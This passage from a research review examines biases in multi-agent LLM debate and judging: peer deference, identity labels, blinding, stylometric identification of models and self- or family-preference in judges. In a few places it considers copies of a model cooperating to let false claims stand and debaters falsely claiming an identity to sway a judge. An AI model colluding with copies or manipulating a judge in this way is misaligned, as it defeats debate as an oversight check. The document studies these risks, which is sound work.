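| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

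The coefficient is positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so the labels usually made agents defer more to their peers. The two exceptions are Mistral on MMLU and GSM8K. The largest coefficient is 0.584, for Qwen-32B on MMLU. With labels, that model adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without labels. Across the table, removing the labels reduces the average absolute gap between these two rates from 0.23 to 0.07.

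One published transcript shows this deference on a question about an infant with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A Llama agent correctly chose transient lactase deficiency. Its peer also argued that the baby could not digest lactose, but gave the letter for fructose intolerance as its final answer. With labels, the agent repeated its own correct reasoning, mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong letter. Without labels, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer.

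### Fewer right answers lost, but little gain in accuracy

Less deference is an improvement only if the agents still accept good corrections. Choi and colleagues therefore counted how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a peer's wrong answer, and how often they switched from wrong to right after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen-32B on MMLU, removing the labels cut the harmful changes by 64.3% and the useful ones by 14.9%. Harmful changes also fell by a larger percentage than useful ones in most other combinations of model and benchmark.

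These percentages are relative reductions. For example, if agents with labels abandoned 70% of the right answers that a peer disputed and corrected 90% of the wrong ones, the reductions would bring those rates to 25% and 77%. These rates are invented, but they fit the reported conformity of 80% with labels and 51% without. If each dispute has one agent who is right and one who is wrong, removing the labels would raise the share of disputed answers that end up right from 60% to 76%.

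Yet the accuracy of the final vote hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it, including Qwen-32B. This is probably partly because copies of one model seldom disagree. The published proportions for Qwen-32B on MMLU are consistent with 125 disagreements among 1,360 answers (272 questions, five copies each). A gain of 16 points on 9% of the answers adds only about 1.5 points overall, and a majority of five would often have been right anyway. Removing labels also adds no evidence about the question, so in Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, as in *Debate or Vote*, an agent's expected belief still doesn't change.

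Identity labels can also help an agent keep a correct answer. The researchers looked at five GPQA questions on which a Llama agent kept a correct answer with labels but abandoned it without them. In four of the five, the agent without labels weighed the answers evenly and settled on the wrong one.

### More rounds, more peers and an expert

The coefficients grew in the second round of discussion, which suggests that deference reinforces itself. The effect of adding peers is less clear. The paper's main text says that identity bias can compound as the number of peers increases, but in its appendix, Qwen-7B's coefficient fell on all four benchmarks when four peers disagreed with the agent instead of one. An agent outnumbered four to one may give way with or without labels, so the labels would make less difference.

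Another appendix tests groups of five agents that have different personas but run on the same model. The agents were instructed to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician, a programmer or a general assistant. On the medical questions, the coefficient was lower than for identical agents in all three models tested, falling from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B. Because the personas all have the same underlying knowledge, the result is little evidence about debates between different model families, such as Claude and GPT.

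Hiding identities can remove useful information. On a medical question, for example, it is sensible to give a doctor's answer more weight, which is impossible without the label. Choi and colleagues looked for such a loss. Removing the labels lowered conformity to the doctor persona from 52% to 35% and to the assistant from 64% to 43%, a fall of about a third in both cases. They conclude that anonymity doesn't meaningfully impair the use of experts in their setting.

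The test is too weak to settle the matter. Working alone, the doctor and the assistant each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so there was no special expertise to lose by hiding identities. The published prompts describe every peer only as another agent, and it is unclear whether any agent knew it was reading a doctor's response. The samples were also probably tiny, since the four rates match 12 and 8 out of 23 for the doctor and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

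### What else the anonymised prompt changed

The two prompts differ in more than their labels. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, so a model that favours whatever it reads last will choose the peer's answer more often. The anonymised prompt removes this advantage by randomising the order. The standard prompt also asks the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" just after presenting the opinions of other agents, which a model could take as a request to give the peer's view more attention. The coefficient counts both effects as identity bias.

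A cleaner experiment would use the same wording and a random order in both conditions and swap only the labels, so that an agent sometimes sees its own answer labeled as a peer's. Any difference between the conditions would then have to come from the labels.

The gaps that remain without labels are also puzzling. Two copies of one model wrote the answers under the same settings, and the prompt lists the answers in random order. If the prompt contains nothing else, an agent can't tell which answer it wrote, even from the style. The average gap should then be zero apart from chance, whatever biases the model has. With 125 disagreements, the standard error is about 0.09, so Qwen-32B's gap of 0.024 on MMLU is well within chance variation.

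Llama-8B's result on MMLU is harder to explain. Without labels, its gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, about as far from zero in the other direction, so the coefficient of 0.307 can be mistaken for the removal of a large bias. The table gives no margins of error, but a gap of −0.157 would be more than two standard errors from zero if there were more than about 150 disagreements. Mistral's gap without labels was negative on all four benchmarks. Some detail of the procedure may still have distinguished an agent's own answer from its peer's. The claim that anonymity eliminates identity bias is therefore too strong, although it is close to true for the two Qwen models.

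### From "self" and "peer" to the names of models

No agent in the experiment ever saw a model name, so by the standard of the running example, the agents were already blinded to each other in both conditions. The large coefficients show that models respond to a label saying who wrote an answer. The experiment didn't test how a GPT model responds when it learns that its opponent is Claude, so these results don't prove that debaters should not know each other's names.

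The remedy from Choi and colleagues doesn't suit debaters with assigned sides either, because it removes the distinction between an agent's own answer and its peer's, which those debaters need. If deference comes from that distinction, hiding the debaters' names won't remove it. Assigned sides may still reduce deference, because debaters are instructed to win and not to adopt the other answer. The agents in the experiment, which revised their answers and voted, had no such instruction. They also had no judge, so the experiment can't show whether identity bias changes a verdict.

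Models from different families also defer to each other when their names are hidden. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had them revise their answers over two rounds. The prompt identified the other models only as "other agents". More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. That count alone could mislead, because a group that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose. But the groups' votes often became less accurate too. On MMLU questions, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%.

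Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not make them abandon right answers less often. The pressure to switch seems to have come from disagreement itself, which blinding cannot remove. A debate with one debater on each side at least prevents either from being outnumbered.

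### Debaters who are told they face a copy

A limited search found no experiment that told debaters with assigned sides which model they were facing and compared the verdicts with those from blinded debates. The closest, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), measured debaters' confidence. Ten models argued six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one debater can win, so the two ratings should average 50.

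When different models debated each other, their average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speech. When each model debated a copy of itself and its instructions said so, the average was 64.1%. The debaters had not yet read anything by their opponents, so the opponents' arguments can't explain the difference. The instructions probably explain it, but they also said that the copy was equally competent, which alone could have lowered the estimates. The size of the difference varied widely between models. DeepSeek's chat model averaged 20 points lower against a copy, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's average hardly changed.

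Another version kept the copy as opponent but described it as a highly skilled debater. Average opening confidence was almost the same, at 63.9%, but it rose by only 6.7 points during the debate, compared with 11.1 points for debaters who knew they faced a copy. So the false description affected how confidence changed during the debate. Prasad and Nguyen did not compare verdicts between these versions. A debater that expects to lose may argue more cautiously, or it may argue just as well and only report lower confidence.

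### Do copies cooperate?

Evidence on cooperation between copies of a model comes from economic games. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a two-player public goods game. Each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so each player earns the most by keeping everything. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

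Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies the second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. In the first study, the false statement raised all four models' average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both players were instructed to maximise their own points, and lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both were instructed to put collective welfare first. For every model except Llama, gaps of two to three points appeared in the first round, before either player had seen a move.

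The effect varied between studies. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally contributed less when told they were playing themselves. The third study used real copies, four to a game. A Sonnet 4 player with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it faced copies, although in the first study it had contributed slightly less. The opponent's name evidently affects how much these models contribute, but the direction of the effect in one study did not predict its direction in the next.

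Copies may also cooperate without recognising each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across ten games and found that most cooperated with their own copies at least as much as with other models. Shared habits could produce this result, because two players that both start by cooperating and then respond in kind will keep cooperating whether or not they know they are the same model. Two copies in a debate could similarly let a false claim stand because neither can tell that it is false.

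Blinding is therefore a poor defence against cooperation between copies. A blinded debater may suspect that it faces a copy of itself, since many experiments use the same model on both sides. The running example addresses the problem more directly by using debaters from different model families. These games don't show that copies collude in debates, though, because the games reward mutual cooperation and a debate with one winner doesn't.

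### Whether to blind the debaters

Hiding the debaters' names from each other helps ensure equal treatment and has no downside. Describing the opponent changes how models behave, sometimes by a lot and in directions that vary with the wording. If A argues timidly because it sees B's name, but B doesn't react to A's, B gains an advantage. Swapping sides and speaking order can't remove that advantage, because the names stay with the models.

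Assigning sides at random greatly weakens the best argument against anonymity, which is that a source's expertise is useful information. Suppose debater B is right far more often than debater A. That record is a reason to believe an answer B chose for itself, but not an answer B was assigned by coin toss. The argument applies again in the open debates that Kenton and colleagues tried, where one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own.

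Knowing the opponent's identity might still help a debater expose errors. For example, a debater that knows its opponent tends to invent references can check those references first. This could help the judge reach the truth, but it could also treat the debaters unequally, because a model trained later may have read a lot about an older opponent that knows nothing about the newer model. Instructing both debaters to check every reference would be fairer and keep most of the benefit.

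An experiment could measure the effect of blinding the debaters. The same two models would argue the same questions, with sides and order balanced. The description of the opponent would vary at random: no name, the true name, a false name or a statement that the opponent is a copy. The judge would read the speeches without these descriptions. A difference in win rates between the true and false names would show that the name itself affects how a model argues. Comparing the judge's accuracy with and without blinding would show whether blinding helps the judge find the correct answer.

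## Whether removing names hides which model is speaking

The experimenter can delete a model's name from instructions and speech labels, but a reader can still learn which model is speaking from its habits of wording, layout and argument. In the running example, this matters most for the judge from family C, which reads all six speeches and decides the result.

### The same text under different names

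For *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write one blog post each for ten titles. Each model then judged all the posts with no author labels, with the true labels, and with two sets of false labels. Without labels, Claude chose its own post as the best 46.7% of the time. It chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labelled as its own, 54.2% when they were labelled as ChatGPT's and 18.5% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when they were labelled as its own and 51.4% when they were labelled as Claude's.

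These swings are large enough to matter, but they don't measure the effect of any single name because the experimenters changed all three labels at once. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's carried Claude's. The study also has only ten titles and no significance tests.

*PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) compared named and blinded judging on a larger scale. Twelve models wrote 35 questions each, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10 under three conditions: names visible and order random, names hidden and order fixed, and names hidden and order random. A model's name bias is its average score from the other models in the first condition minus that in the third, since those two differ only in whether the judges see names. The more recognisable models scored higher when their names were visible. The paper measured position bias in the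 same way and found that being shown first added 0.39 points on average.

When names were hidden and the order was random, the models' average scores also correlated strongly with their accuracy, at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions. Margalit and colleagues don't report these correlations for judges who saw names, so their results don't show that blinding made the judges more accurate.

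A label can change a score even if it doesn't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The instructions described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and the description was true in half the cases. Selections described as the model's own were rated 0.43 points higher on average than those attributed to another model, and all ten models showed a difference in this direction. The true source of a selection had no detectable effect, which the experimenters expected because they had paired selections with similar earlier ratings.

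Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals rated from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A separate judge wrote neither side's speeches, so no honest protocol would label a speech as the judge's own. The result is still a reason to describe both debaters to the judge in exactly the same words.

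### An anonymous courtroom

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a procedure modelled on a trial that hides identities. An advocate or a team of three argues for each of two competing answers to a question. A judge scores the arguments, and a jury of five then reads an anonymised transcript and votes. The jurors have personas such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the jury agreed with human raters 85.1% of the time after one round with teams of advocates, and 86.3% after several rounds with single advocates. A single judge without a debate agreed with them 72.5% of the time.

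Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the reduction in bias to anonymity, but they never ran the procedure without it. In the main experiments GPT-4-Turbo also played every role, so the advocates' model names could not have favoured either side. The one-round version gained 12.6 points over the single judge, and the researchers attribute all of that gain to using five jurors instead of one (8.8 points) and to the personas (3.8 points). They also define a measure of how often the evaluator wrongly prefers an answer from its own family, but give no value for it. D3 is therefore a useful design to copy, but these results do not show whether blinding the judge helps.

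### Names that stay in the files

Deleting the names from the speeches may not remove them from everything a model reads. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), model judges scored 90 texts, each under several filenames and twelve times per filename. The filenames biased the scores. Part of the bias was the same for every text, but the part that varied from text to text was often stronger. A name that raises some scores and lowers others can change many verdicts even if its average effect is near zero.

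Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, describes a similar problem. Three model advocates score political statements, read each other's scores and may revise their own. They also receive notes labelled with the name of the fact-checking model that wrote them. When Dietrich hid the advocates' names from each other but left the fact-checker's, the average shift towards the other advocates' scores changed by at most 0.018 points on a scale from −2 to +2. An effect appeared only when Dietrich removed the names from both places, and Dietrich concludes that the effects of the two sets of names had been cancelling each other out. The safest course is to search each debater's and judge's complete input, including filenames, tags and tool outputs, for anything that identifies a model.

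### Recognising a model by its writing

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting early research on whether models recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that this ability was associated with a preference for their own text. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models instead picked the answer they considered best.

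*Know Thyself?* (2025) also reports that models did little better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a text. When asked whether they had written it themselves, most almost always said no. With ten possible authors, a model that always said no would be right 90% of the time, and most of the models scored below that.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to tell models apart by their responses do so with high accuracy, and that even the first few words of a response carry some information about which model wrote it.

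*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed political statements under identical instructions, and Dietrich removed the models' names. The table shows how well three readers could identify which model wrote each analysis.

| Reader | Preparation | Possible authors | Result |
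|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 4 | about 24% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4 | 70.4% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 labelled examples | 4 | 99.6% correct |
| T5-base, a small classifier | trained on such analyses | 4, plus "unknown" | F1 of 0.978 |

F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications, and a score of 1 is perfect. With four possible authors, chance is 25%, so Llama was guessing, though it was tested on only about 200 texts. The small classifier was scored on statements it had never seen, and in cross-validation it performed nearly as well with only about 440 training texts. The text evidently contains enough information to identify its author, but not every reader can use it.

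Claude correctly identified its own texts 79.1% of the time, which Dietrich takes as tentative evidence of self-recognition. That is doubtful, because Claude identified Gemini's texts even more often, at 96.9%. The texts were also single analyses rather than debate turns, and a model might show fewer of its habits when it has an assigned side and a 150-word limit.

A reader may also have to identify a model newer than any it has seen. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a classifier that compares how likely a text is under each model family's writing style. It was right 74.3% of the time when both the subject matter and the model version were new to it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that errors tend to occur between models of the same family. Style may therefore reveal a model's family more reliably than the exact model, which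 matters if a judge favours its own family.

A model can sometimes be identified even when none of the wording is its own. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, all the models chose from the same 200 sentences, and a simple classifier identified the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Debaters also choose which arguments to make, and those choices may identify them however the arguments are worded.

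### What several rounds add

A longer debate gives the judge more evidence of which model is speaking. Suppose a judge knows that one debater comes from family A and the other from family B, and initially thinks the first debater is equally likely to be either. If the style of each of that debater's speeches is twice as likely from A as from B, the odds after one speech are 2 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 67%. After three speeches, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

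The opponent's speeches are evidence too, because if one debater is B, the other must be A. If they are equally informative, all six speeches together give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Real odds would rise more slowly, since the second appearance of a habit is weaker evidence than the first. More text also doesn't help every reader. In *Know Thyself?*, the models recognised their own writing less accurately as the texts got longer.

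More rounds also give a debater more chances to reveal which model it is. Dietrich notes that Gemini models may mention that Google trained them, and that GPT-5.2 keeps repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated". A debater that refuses to continue may cite its developer's policy. A debater might also name itself to impress the judge, and with judges like those Saraf and colleagues used, almost any debater could gain by claiming to be Claude. The experimenter should therefore forbid claims about identity and remove any that remain, true or false.

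### Testing whether the blinding held

Clinical trial researchers sometimes ask patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they received. If nearly everyone who took the drug guesses correctly, perhaps because of its side effects, the blinding didn't work. After a debate, an experimenter can similarly ask a judge or a debater which model they think was speaking, and should allow "don't know" as an answer.

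Bang's blinding index, a common measure in such trials, is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all answers including "don't know". It is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Trials report it separately for each treatment, so a debate study would report it for each model family.

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates between A and B and guesses who the first debater was, with these invented results:

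| First debater | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 debates) | 30 | 10 | 10 | (30 − 10)/50 = 0.4 |
| B (50 debates) | 25 | 15 | 10 | (15 − 25)/50 = −0.2 |

The index of 0.4 for A mostly reflects the judge's tendency to guess A, since it also guesses A for half of B's debates. The average of the two indices, 0.1, better measures whether the judge can tell the families apart, because a judge that always guessed A would score 1 and −1, which average zero. The standard error of the 0.1 average is about 0.08, so the result is compatible with no recognition.

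With more than two possible authors, wrong guesses are more common by chance, so the index needs a correction to keep the expected score for random guessing at zero. With four, the correction divides the share of wrong guesses by three before subtracting it from the share of correct ones. Claude's 70.4% in Dietrich's experiment then gives 0.704 − 0.296/3, or about 0.61, and Llama's 24% gives about −0.01.

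The judge's guess about which model is speaking should not influence its verdict. To keep the two separate, an experimenter can give the transcript to a fresh copy of the judge and ask only about identity, whereas patients in a clinical trial can only answer after the trial. Asking each debater which model it faced and whether it suspected a copy of itself is also useful.

A judge may correctly guess which model is speaking without noticing anything about its style, by assuming that the stronger arguments came from the model with the better reputation. Similarly, patients in clinical trials who get better may guess that they took the drug. Comparing the judge's guesses in debates that one model won with those in debates it lost helps to detect whether the judge is guessing from argument quality.

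### Why a failed guess does not prove neutrality

A judge that can't name the author may still prefer the author's style, because a model may favour the kind of text to which it assigns high probability (see "Choosing a judge from a third model family"). Models may also be reluctant to answer. *Know Thyself?* leaves open whether its models could not recognise their own text or systematically refused to say that they might have written it. A blinding index near zero therefore shows only that the judge did not report the identity. A trained classifier is a stricter test because it measures whether the text contains identifying information.

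A recognisable author also does not necessarily receive special treatment. In a study by Chae and colleagues, most judges rating unlabelled selections gave their own a higher average, and a classifier could have recognised many of those selections. But the preference was only 0.003 points on the seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' severity and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied.

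### Remedies and the damage they can do

Deleting self-references takes little work and rarely harms the debate, except when the question is about an AI company. In a debate over whether Google published a certain result, a filter that removes the word "Google" removes the subject of the debate. A person or a model should therefore check whether each mention refers to the speaker before deleting it.

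Putting all speeches in a common format, without headings, bullet points or bold type, only partly hides which model is speaking. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* attributes just a moderate share of the differences between models to formatting. Short speeches lose little without it, although a calculation or a comparison of dates may be harder to follow.

Small changes of wording can also make judges less likely to recognise their own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports this effect after a model outside the pool of judges replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. The effect was greatest for the more capable judges. Changing two words probably would not defeat a trained classifier. Even a two-word change can alter the meaning of an argument in a legal or scientific debate, for example if "manslaughter" replaces "murder".

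The most thorough method is to have another model paraphrase every speech in a neutral style before anyone else reads it. Dietrich considers this one of only two ways to anonymise a system fully (the other is to choose models whose styles do not identify them), but warns that it may change the meaning. A paraphrase that turns "no significant effect" into "no effect" gives the opponent a false claim to attack. The rewriting model can also correct a debater's mistakes without the judge knowing. For example, if a debater argues that 91 is not prime because 7 times 13 is 93, the paraphrase might change 93 to 91. Verified quotations have to stay unchanged, or the program that checks them will not find them in the source.

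Paraphrasing may also fail to hide the author, because it keeps the debater's choice of arguments. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of their judges, rewrite all 90 research proposals in a uniform style, but they did not report whether a reader could still identify who wrote each one. The rewriting model also adds its own style to both sides. In the running example, this model should come from a fourth family, so that the judge doesn't read speeches in the style of A, B or C.

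Hiding the names, deleting self-references and using a common format take little effort, so they are worth doing in every debate. Paraphrasing the speeches is better as a check on the result than as part of the main protocol. The judge would decide each debate from the original speeches, and a fresh copy of the judge would decide it from the paraphrased ones. If model A wins much less often after paraphrasing, but the judge is just as accurate on questions with known answers, A's style probably helped it win. If the judge is less accurate, the paraphrasing probably damaged the arguments.

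## Choosing a judge from a third model family

In the running example, models from families A and B debate and a model from family C judges. Even with blinding, a judge can favour its own text (self-preference) or favour text from its own family more than the text's quality explains (family preference). The judge from family C cannot show either bias because no model from its family wrote any of the speeches.

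A judge from a third family can still be biased, however. C may rate A's style higher than B's, or it may have been trained on much of the same text as A and make many of the same mistakes.

### Self-preference and family preference

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer. To account for this, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown without names and in random order.

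All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. One of those seven judges came from the same family as the model that wrote the answer. If models also favour answers from their own family, 1.22 understates the gap between how a model ranks its own answer and how a judge from another family would rank it.

Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions, so names were not its source. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated doctor-patient consultations, and it did not clearly change as the judges read more turns. These consultations are more like a debate transcript than single answers are, but nobody in them argues against an opponent.

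In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to separate a judge's preference for its own text from its preference for text by other models in its family. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and three trained people rated every answer. The researchers then predicted each judge's score from the human score, adjusting separately for the judge's general leniency, its own text and text from its family. In their illustration, a judge gives an answer 0.8 times its human score and adds 0.25 if it wrote the answer. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's 0.40.

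GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in their families, higher than the human ratings justified. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Self-preference is therefore common but not universal, and an experimenter can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores.

A separate judge can still come from the same model family as a debater. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) excluded as judges all seven models in its main comparison, as well as GPT-4, which had helped to build its test questions. It used Gemma-2-27B for its accuracy and speed, although a smaller Gemma was among the seven. This choice rules out self-preference but leaves family preference possible in any debate with the smaller Gemma.

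### Two early debate experiments

An early warning about judges in debates came from Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Their debaters argued over answers to problems such as translating an ambiguous sentence, and the second debater had instructions to disagree with the first. GPT-4 judged 200 debates in each of these arrangements:

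| First debater | Second debater | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When the debaters were different models, the GPT-4 judge chose the GPT-4 debater's answer in 256 of the 385 debates that had a winner (66%). Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge prefers the debater that runs on the same model.

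The figures don't establish self-preference, because GPT-4 was also the better debater. Working alone, it solved 51% of the arithmetic puzzles in the same paper, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an unbiased judge would probably have favoured it too. Having other models judge the same debates would help test this. If they also chose GPT-4 about two-thirds of the time, there would be no sign of self-preference. Since both debaters came from OpenAI, the experiment can't show whether a judge favours models from its own family.

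Liang and colleagues recommend using either the same model for both debaters and the judge, or a judge that differs from the debaters. If one model fills every role, any self-preference helps both sides equally, but the debates cannot compare two models. The running example uses a different model as the judge and also requires it to come from a third family.

A small early experiment used this three-family design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each of 50 questions twice, swapping roles the second time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. Gemini won somewhat more often. Although the judge was unrelated to either debater, there was only one, so it is impossible to tell whether Gemini argued better or wrote in a style that GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to favor. In some mathematics and physics debates, the debaters also abandoned their assigned answers, which makes the win rates harder to interpret.

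### Separating preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters*, the study by Awuni and colleagues that found high rates of order reversal, mainly examined family preference. The researchers used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so there were 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw an answer it had written, which rules out self-preference.

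A family's *support* from a judge is its average score over all prompts and opponents, after averaging the two orders. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other three families' answers an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The same calculation gives −0.004 for the Yi judge and Yi's answers. These differences alone do not establish that the Qwen judge favoured its own family or that the Yi judge did not.

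This comparison confuses preference with quality. To see why, write the support that judge *j* gives to candidate family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*_c + *g*_jc.

The strength of family *c*, *b*_c, is how far its average support from the four judges lies above or below 0.5. *g*_jc is the extra support it receives from judge *j*, relative to that average. Each comparison divides one point between two families, so the four families' support from any one judge averages 0.5. The strengths therefore add up to zero, and so do each judge's four extra terms. Each family's extra terms also add up to zero across the judges, because *b*_c already includes the average.

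A judge from family *f* gives its own family 0.5 + *b*_f + *g*_ff. The other three families must balance this, so their average is 0.5 − (*b*_f + *g*_ff)/3. Subtracting one from the other gives

(4/3)(*b*_f + *g*_ff),

which includes the family's strength. A judge whose family writes good answers will look biased even if it has no special liking for them.

The solution is to hold the candidate fixed and change the judge. Family *f* still gets 0.5 + *b*_f + *g*_ff from its own judge. From the other three judges it gets an average of 0.5 + *b*_f − *g*_ff/3, because their extra terms have to cancel *g*_ff. The difference is now

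(4/3)*g*_ff,

and the strength has dropped out.

The other three judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.544, while the Qwen judge gave them 0.620. The lift from having a Qwen judge is therefore 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. The remaining 0.084 of the 0.160 apparent bias came from the strength of Qwen's answers, which did well with every judge. The table gives both calculations for each family.

| Family | Support from own judge | Average from other judges | Lift | Misleading comparison within one judge |
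|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Yi's lift is the same as Qwen's, but the comparison within one judge doesn't show it. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, so even a judge that favoured them gave them slightly less than half the points.

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues analysed the data in 72 ways, varying factors such as how they treated ties and the size of the judge. The estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the main estimate to 3.7 points.

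### Checking the result against people

Comparing judges on the same candidate controls for the average strength of the candidate's family, but a judge might still be better than other judges at recognising what is good about answers from its own family. To test this, Awuni and colleagues asked three people with graduate training in language technology to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They dropped one annotator under criteria set in advance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 also had verdicts from all four judges.

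On those pairs, the researchers estimated the effect of a shared family with and without the human verdict in their statistical model. If judges favoured models from their own family only when those models gave better answers, adding the human verdict should have shrunk the effect. Instead, it rose from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. An effect of 0.370 would raise an even chance of winning to about 59%.

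This is good but inconclusive evidence that judges favor their own model family's outputs partly for reasons other than quality. The two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the 400 pairs, so their judgments are a noisy measure of quality. A judge could still be responding to real differences in quality that the annotators missed.

### Predictable text as an explanation

A language model gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the text before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how predictable a text is to that model. Awuni and colleagues calculated this for the first 400 characters of every answer. It averaged −0.69 when the judge and the answer came from the same model family and −1.38 when they did not. The judge therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from its own family and about 25% in other answers.

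Judges also gave more support to answers they found more predictable. When the researchers added predictability to their model of all the data, the effect of a shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

This analysis cannot establish that predictability causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of model can change when a new variable is added, even without a causal link. Another feature, such as a habit of explaining things in a certain order, could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. A proper test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

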